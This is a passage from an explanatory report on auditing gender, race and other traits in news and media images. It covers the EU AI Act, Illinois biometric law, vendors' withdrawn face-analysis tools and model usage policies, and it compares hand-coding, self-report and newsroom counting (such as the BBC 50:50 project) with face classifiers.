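| Recognises famous people | Yes | Only for live use by police | Yes |

According to the 2025 guidelines, a system that categorises people by skin colour isn't prohibited, so a team that recorded skin tone on the Monk scale would avoid the ban that applies to the label "Black". Earlier audits found that skin tone and racial labels measure different things, but the law gives European researchers a new reason to prefer tone.

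The line between race and ethnic origin is harder to defend. The draft guidelines prohibit inferring race and treat inferring ethnic origin as high-risk, but don't explain how to tell the two apart in a photograph. FairFace counts "Latino" as a race, while many people consider it an ethnicity. Labeling a face White could therefore be illegal, while using the same network to label a face Latino could be only high-risk.

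The row on emotions affects audits of smiling. Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile isn't emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer a feeling. Counting smiles should therefore be fine, but reporting that a quarter of the faces showed "joy", as one audit of news photographs did, would trigger the high-risk rules.

The last row complicates Hong and colleagues' suggestion to look up how famous people describe their own race. The software would have to recognise them first, and the European Commission gives matching faces in broadcast archives against a database of public figures as an example of a high-risk system. A method that relies on how people describe themselves can therefore carry more legal duties than one that guesses their gender from a cropped face.

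A provider can opt out of high-risk status for some minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human decision, if it documents why and registers the system. An audit makes no decisions about the people pictured, so it ought to qualify for this exemption, though it doesn't neatly match any of the listed tasks.

### Do auditors have to tell the people pictured?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must be told no later than when they first encounter the system. The duty seems to cover gender and age labels too, since *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives a system that groups visitors by age as an example. However, Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the guidelines on Article 50, all biometric categorisation systems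 are high-risk unless prohibited, which doesn't fit the draft guidelines' treatment of age and gender.

The notice requirement in Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes sense for a camera in a shop, where the owner can put up a sign, but not much sense for a news photograph from last year. A woman photographed at a protest has never been near the software, so it isn't clear that she is "exposed" to it. If she is, a team analysing 100,000 pictures would have to find and inform everyone in them. Article 50 has an exception for crime detection but, unlike the GDPR, none for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort. A public notice on the project's website would be a sensible precaution, though few of the people pictured would ever read it.

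### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The amendment did not change the wording or start date of the ban on inferring race, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the systems discussed here, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

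Before the amendments, only providers of high-risk AI systems could use sensitive data to find bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Sensitive data may be used only if the work is impossible with anonymous or synthetic data. No other party may get access to the sensitive data, and its holder must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

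The permission mostly doesn't cover auditors who look for bias in media images, because it concerns bias in AI systems, and a newspaper's choice of pictures isn't an AI system. It could cover a company that labels the people in its training images to find out why its image generator produces so few pictures of women of colour. The university team could perhaps use it to check whether its own classifier makes more mistakes on Black women. Even then, the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and an error of two points in a table about newspapers may not qualify.

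A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. It still had to go through the legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reviewed it on 1 July.

### Illinois and the lawsuits over face datasets

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. Companies fear Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 more than any other state biometric law, because it lets individuals sue without showing harm. The act requires a company to get written consent before it collects biometric identifiers, including a "scan of face geometry". Each person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Under a 2024 amendment, each person can claim only once, rather than once for every scan.

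Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs and demographic data, so it covers neither a picture nor the label "Black woman", but it may cover the measurements that software extracts from the face. Several judges have let people sue over face geometry taken from photographs, but in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that Facebook's "face signatures" fell outside the act because they couldn't identify anyone. Under that reasoning, a face-recognition embedding carries more legal risk than a classifier's output, even if the classifier labels race.

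Two Illinois men whose photographs were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. They also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. A judge refused to dismiss the main claims against IBM in 2020. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because they had obtained the dataset outside Illinois and the act doesn't apply to conduct elsewhere. Those two rulings therefore didn't settle whether an auditor in Chicago can legally annotate a stranger's face.

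Companies that identified individuals paid far more than those that only sorted people into groups. Facebook settled a suit over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million. Clearview AI, which scraped billions of faces to build a search engine for police, agreed in 2022 to stop selling database access to most private businesses in the United States. In a later class settlement, it gave the people affected a claim on 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

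A university team would face little legal risk under Illinois's biometric privacy act because of two exemptions that wouldn't cover a commercial auditor. The act doesn't apply to government bodies, which should protect public universities. It also exempts financial institutions, and judges have dismissed suits against private universities, including Northwestern and DePaul, on the grounds that handling student loans makes them financial institutions.

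### What the technology companies withdrew

For many auditors, decisions by a few companies have mattered more than any law. Race labels were the first to disappear, and when An, Kwak and colleagues compared four commercial face-analysis services in 2018, only Face++ offered them. This helps explain why An and Kwak's study of brand images was limited to three racial categories.

Next, in February 2020, Google told developers that its image-labelling service would stop tagging people as "man" or "woman" and call them "person" instead. Google said that nobody can infer gender from appearance, and that the labels conflicted with its principles on unfair bias.

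Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that it would retire software for inferring gender, age, emotion, smiles, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers could use it until 30 June 2023. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the risk of stereotyping and discrimination.

Amazon's Rekognition service still labels each face with a binary gender, an age range and a set of expressions, but not a race. Amazon warns in its documentation that the gender label describes how a person looks in one picture, so a male actor in a wig and earrings might be labeled female. It advises customers not to use the label for decisions about individuals and says it is best suited to aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women among a platform's users, which is roughly how a media image audit would use it.

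Google and Amazon both accept that appearance doesn't establish a person's gender, but they draw opposite conclusions. Amazon's position suits auditors better, but its advice doesn't prevent a customer from sorting job applicants by gender.

### Rules for vision-language models

Vision-language models can produce the labels that the older services dropped, so providers control this labeling through usage policies. Anthropic's September 2025 policy closely follows the AI Act. It forbids using biometric data to infer race and the other traits listed in the Act, but the policy's list doesn't include gender. The rule applies worldwide, so an American researcher who could legally label race at home may not use Claude to do it.

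OpenAI's policy of October 2025 is vaguer and possibly broader. It bans classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. A strict reading could extend this ban to gender. The December 2024 version of Google's policy for its generative models mentions neither race nor gender. It forbids using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and allows some exceptions for scientific and educational work.

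None of these policies specifies whether a count that discards the individual labels is acceptable. An auditor who needs race labels should ask the provider for written permission. Testing the model on a few pictures doesn't establish permission, because a model may label a face even when the provider's policy forbids the request.

Downloadable models avoid some of these problems, since nobody can switch them off. Girrbach and colleagues used three of them to label web images. But their licences can restrict how people use them. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids inferring demographic information about people without a legal right to do so, and since 2024 its licence for the versions that accept images has excluded people and companies based in the EU.

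### What auditors lost

Researchers can no longer repeat some published audits. Kwak and An used Microsoft's software to find that women smiled more than men in photographs from seven news outlets, and the software no longer offers those measurements. Another team could test the same idea with a different tool, but if the results disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether the photographs or the software caused the difference.

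The withdrawals also affected outsiders more than insiders. Two years after Google removed gender from its public service, Google Research supplied the software for Baruah and colleagues' study of television drama, which labelled every face feminine or masculine. Google may well have trusted a supervised project more than unknown customers. But a critic who wanted to check the Geena Davis Institute's figures couldn't buy the Google technology that the institute had used to measure gender.

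Most independent auditors now run open classifiers themselves, often ones trained on FairFace. This takes more work but gives them more control, because a saved model will still produce the same labels in ten years.

Changing tools in the middle of a series is the most awkward problem. Suppose women are 30% of the faces in a newspaper every year. The old service labelled 95% of the women correctly and 2% of the men as women, so the audit found 29.9% women. The replacement labels 97% of the women correctly but 6% of the men as women, which gives 33.3%. The audit would show a rise of more than three points in a year, although the true share had not changed. An auditor who learns early enough that a tool will be withdrawn can run both tools on the same pictures and measure the difference. Microsoft gave its existing customers a year to do this.

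## When is face classification necessary, and what can replace it?

An auditor who has lost access to a commercial service, or who can't lawfully use software to label race, may not need software, because for many questions two people can label enough faces in an afternoon.

### How many faces are enough?

This formula gives the number of randomly chosen faces needed to estimate a group's share with 95% confidence:

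faces needed = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) ÷ margin²

Estimating a share near 30% with a margin of error of three percentage points requires a sample of 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03², or 896 faces. The size of the collection hardly matters, so about 900 faces are enough whether a newspaper published 20,000 pictures of people last year or two million.

The formula assumes that faces are sampled independently, but people in the same picture tend to be alike. A photograph of a men's football team, for example, adds eleven men at once. If pictures contain three people on average and the correlation between people in the same picture is 0.2, an auditor needs about 1.4 times as many faces, or 1,250.

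The table leaves out that adjustment. It assumes that two people label each face and take ten seconds each.

| What the auditor wants to know | Faces | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share at one outlet, ±3 points | 900 | 5 |
| The same for 100 outlets | 90,000 | 500 |
| The same for 100 outlets, every month for a year | 1.08 million | 6,000 |
| Change in one outlet's share between two years, ±1 point | 32,000 | 180 |
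| Share of a group that makes up about 2% of faces, ±0.5 points | 3,000 | 17 |
| How often Black women smile, if they are 3% of faces, ±3 points | 30,000 | 170 |

Six thousand hours is a year of full-time work for three or four people. A rich broadcaster could pay for that, but most universities and campaign groups could not, so software has the clearest advantage in tracking many outlets every month.

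Even then, people have to check the software at each outlet. If it disagrees with coders on 5% of faces, about 210 hand-labelled faces per outlet are enough to correct the figures to within three points. That makes 21,000 faces for 100 outlets, provided each outlet's errors stay about the same all year. With the 13% disagreement that Pew found on news photographs from Facebook, each outlet would need about 555 faces. If the errors also varied enough to require a new check every month, the total would be about 670,000 faces, nearly two thirds of the work the software was supposed to save.

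Some large projects could have answered their main question by hand. Hong and colleagues labelled 6,000 faces to check their classifier, and those labels were enough to estimate women's overall share of cable news faces to within 1.2 percentage points. The team did need software to follow more than a thousand people over nearly ten years and to match faces with the words spoken at the time. Software is also hard to avoid for live counts and for finding rare cases among thousands of pictures, as the British advertising regulator did.

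### Comparing the methods

| Method | Accuracy | Main cost | Intrusion | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding a random sample | As good as the coders' agreement | Coders' time | Strangers judge appearance, but of few people | Rare groups, short-lived changes |
| Asking people | Best for identity, if most people answer | Forms and reminders | People decide what to disclose | Anyone the auditor can't contact |
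| Counting in the newsroom | Depends on the rules and on honest reporting | A little staff time every day | Low, unless staff keep detailed records | People the staff didn't choose |
| Names and public biographies | High for people who have described themselves | Research on each person | Requires identifying people | Everyone without a name |
| Skin tone without race | Sensitive to lighting | Coders' time | No racial label | Race and identity |
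| Face classifier | High for gender in clear pictures, poor for several racial groups | Setting up and checking | Processes every face | Missed faces, roles, non-binary people |

Hand-coding a sample is the best starting point for an outsider, because coders can also record people's roles.

The sample has to cover the whole period, though. Lis Howell and Suzanne Franks of City St George's, University of London, have monitored experts on Britain's main news programmes for ten years. Press Gazette reports that for their latest count, researchers covered six programmes every weekday for one week a month from November to April. They found 1.97 male experts for each woman, so women were about 34% of the experts, up from 20% at the start of 2014. In March 2021 the ratio had fallen to 1.6, because programmes were interviewing many female health workers and care home managers about the pandemic.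 Male politicians dominated the following month. A sample of a thousand faces from that March alone would have given a precise estimate for an unusual month, but not a reliable one for the whole period.

### The BBC's 50:50 project

Programme makers can count contributors as they work and ask their guests questions that an outsider can't. Ros Atkins, a BBC News presenter, started the best-known scheme of this kind, the 50:50 project, in 2016 or 2017 (accounts differ). Teams count the contributors to their own output and aim for 50% women over a month.

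In *Getting the ratio right* (2021), Nina Goswami, who worked on the project for the BBC, explains how teams count contributors. Each contributor counts once, however often they appear, and teams count only the people they were free to choose. If the prime minister announces new restrictions, the team doesn't count him, because it has to report what he said, but it does count the business owner it picked to respond. The BBC says it always uses the best contributor, so 50% is a target, not a quota.

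Most teams record the gender they perceive, drawing on public information such as a contributor's pronouns, according to Current's *Born at the BBC, a framework for balancing gender representation in content*. Some ask contributors directly.

The project later added ethnicity and disability. *Inside the BBC 50:50 project's equity efforts* (Goswami, 2022) gives the usual targets as 20% for Black, Asian and minority ethnic contributors and 12% for disabled people. Teams adjust these to their audience, so the ethnicity target is 8% in Scotland and 50% in London. Of the teams that had monitored disability for more than 18 months, 53% met their target in March 2022, up from 18% when they began. A face classifier could not have produced the disability figures, because most disabilities don't show in a face.

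The results for women look impressive, but they depend on the month:

| Period | What the BBC counted | Reached 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Programmes that had monitored for at least a year | 74% |
| March 2020 | Teams that sent in data | About 67% |
| June to November 2020 | 2,563 snapshots of output | 48% |
| March 2021 | 578 sets of data | 70% |
| March 2022 | Teams that sent in data | 61% |

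The 2019 figure comes from Press Gazette, the 2021 figure from FIPP's *Latest BBC 5050 Project results reveal significant progress on gender equality* (2021), and the others from Goswami. March 2020 and March 2021 were "challenge months", when the BBC urged teams to reach the target. Teams may have tried harder in those months, or teams with poor results may not have reported them, since taking part is voluntary. Current's writer, who once processed diversity forms for the BBC's children's channels, saw a similar problem there. Shows with more diverse casts were more likely to send in their forms, which made the totals look better than they should have.

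The share of teams that reach 50% women is also a crude measure, because it rises when a team moves from 49% to 50% but not when one moves from 10% to 40%.

Outside counts find a lower share of women on the same programmes. By the BBC's own count, women were 49% of contributors to the *News at Ten* in April 2019. *BBC review finds older women pushed off screen as men gain 'gravitas'* (Lee, 2026) reports that a review ordered by the BBC's board found just over two male experts for every woman on the programme, so women were slightly less than a third. The balance may have changed between the two counts, but the counting rules probably matter more. Howell and Franks, for example, count politicians and chief executives as experts, and a 50:50 team would leave many of them out. The BBC's method is better for judging its journalists' choices, and the outside counts are closer to what viewers see.

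The project was still running in 2024, when its leader, Miranda Holt, spoke at a conference that Lacroix (2024) describes. It is unclear whether the BBC still runs it at the end of 2026. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, has also adopted the method. Although the method avoids face classification, people still disagree about whether anyone should be counting. The Daily Declaration's *ABC's Secret 'Diversity & Inclusion' Playbook Exposed in Newly Released FOI Files* (2025), an openly hostile account, treats the ABC's tracking of its sources as evidence of political bias.

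### Names, biographies and staff records

Captions name many of the people in news photographs, so an auditor can look up how those people describe themselves. This needs no face analysis if the caption makes clear who is who.

Video rarely has such captions, so Hong and colleagues used Amazon's celebrity recognition service and trained their own classifiers for people it missed. They found, for example, that Donald Trump had 342 hours of screen time between January and May 2016, while his closest Republican rival, Ted Cruz, had 130. But they identified only people with at least ten hours on screen, and more than half of the faces in the news belonged to people they did not identify.

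Recognition software can also identify some famous people more accurately than others. In the 2019 test by Raji and colleagues, Microsoft's service named 99% of the celebrities correctly, Clarifai's 95% and Amazon's 87%. All three were least accurate on darker-skinned women, scoring 4 to 10.5 percentage points lower than on the group they identified best. An audit that relied on such a service would undercount famous Black women even if every biography it used were correct.

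The biographies also need checking. Raji and colleagues took the celebrities' ethnicity from two fan websites, which may record what fans believe. An auditor should note where each person stated their own gender or race, and enter "unknown" if they never did. Guessing gender from a first name or race from a surname only replaces one perceived label with another.

For staff, employers' records are better still. The BBC review had data on almost 1,500 presenters, so nobody had to guess ages from faces. Women outnumbered men among those under 50, but there were 394 men and 237 women over 50, and 57 men and 11 women over 70. Such records don't show who gets airtime, but a count of airtime can mislead too. The reviewers found noticeably few Black reporters and presenters, and warned the BBC against relying on one prominent newsreader, Clive Myrie. Counting faces could make the newsroom look diverse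 because he appears so often.

### Recording skin tone without race

If the question is about colourism, coders can match each face in a sample to a tone on the Monk scale and leave race out. They should do this without knowing the person's race. In the celebrity test by Raji and colleagues, the "darker" group came from people tagged Black with skin types 3 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the "lighter" group from people tagged White with types 1 to 3. Someone with type 3 skin could be in either group, depending on the racial tag, so comparing the groups partly compares people by race.

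### A procedure for one newspaper

Suppose a regional newspaper has had four picture editors in ten years, and a university team wants to know whether women's share of the people pictured shifted when each new editor arrived. The team needs monthly figures for six sections over the whole ten years, because it has to know how much the share moves in an ordinary month. Doing this by hand would take 645,000 labels and about 3,600 hours, so there is a good case for using software.

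The team should write down its question, the unit it will count, and the comparison it will make before it looks at any results. Here it counts every face above a stated minimum size. It compares the newspaper's pictures with earlier ones from the same paper, so it doesn't need to decide what share of women would be fair.

The team should also consult paid advisers before it chooses the categories. They should include women who work in news, transgender and non-binary people, and members of the racial groups the team wants to count. Raji and colleagues warn that efforts to represent a marginalised group can turn into tokenism, which would happen, for example, if the team showed the advisers a finished report. The advisers need to be able to change the plan, perhaps by asking the team to drop a category or to interview non-binary contributors instead of looking for them in photographs.

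Software should label gender only. Five of the newspaper's readers can label race instead, using 900 faces from each year, which would take about 125 hours in total. If a group makes up 5% of the faces, the estimate of its yearly share will have a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The readers can also record each person's role and how they are portrayed. Data protection law still applies to racial labels assigned by people, so the team needs a legal basis for them.

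The gender labels should read "perceived as a woman", "perceived as a man" and "unclear", in the tables as well as in the methods section. The team should report the number of unclear faces separately. If 270 of 1,000 faces are labelled as women, 630 as men and 100 as unclear, women are 30% of the faces labelled as women or men, but their share of all the faces could be from 27% to 37%.

To check the software, coders label 200 faces from each section in each year without seeing the software's labels. That is 12,000 faces, or about 67 hours' work. The coders should start from whole photographs so that they include faces the detector missed. The team should then report the errors for women and men separately.

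Suppose the software labels 24% of the faces in one year's business pages as women. In the 200 checked faces, it mislabels eight women as men and two men as women, so it counts 50 women and the coders count 56. The software therefore undercounts women by three percentage points, and the team should publish 27%, with a margin of about three points either way. The same correction applies to every month of that year, so the differences between months don't change. If the newspaper switched to smaller pictures in June, the team should check the months before and after separately.

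These error rates apply only to one newspaper and one period. Raji and colleagues point out that users can't tell when a test set has gone out of date unless its makers say what it is suitable for. The team should therefore say which sections and years it checked, so that nobody applies its accuracy figure to other material, such as a fashion magazine.

A study can publish its code, coding rules, totals and error tables, but not the labels of individual faces. It should withhold totals for very small groups, delete any embeddings as soon as the software has used them, and keep only the checked sample, under restricted access, until a deletion date announced in advance. Keeping the sample for a year after publication would give critics time to ask for a recheck.

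### When the audit should not go ahead

If the team only wanted yearly figures for the whole newspaper, it should not run the software, because labeling 900 faces by hand for each year would be enough and would take five hours. It also should not use a classifier to count transgender or non-binary people or to study hiring, since the newspaper could ask people directly.

The team should also stop if it can't afford the hand checks, because uncorrected figures might put the sections in the wrong order. The same applies if the change it hopes to detect is smaller than the error it can't remove, or if it has no lawful way to collect the pictures.

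Some photographs are too dangerous to process in bulk. If the newspaper covers protests in a country that jails protesters, or publishes photographs of asylum seekers in hiding, a leaked file could lead to someone being detained. The team should leave those pictures out and say so, or have a few people count them on paper without recording who or where anyone is. If such pictures are the subject of the audit and even a paper count would be unsafe, the audit should not take place.

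The hardest case is an audit that its advisers oppose. One adviser's objection needn't end the project, since members of a group disagree with one another. But if most advisers from a group think labelling its members would do them more harm than good, the team should drop that label, even though this will make the group's absence from the newspaper harder to prove.
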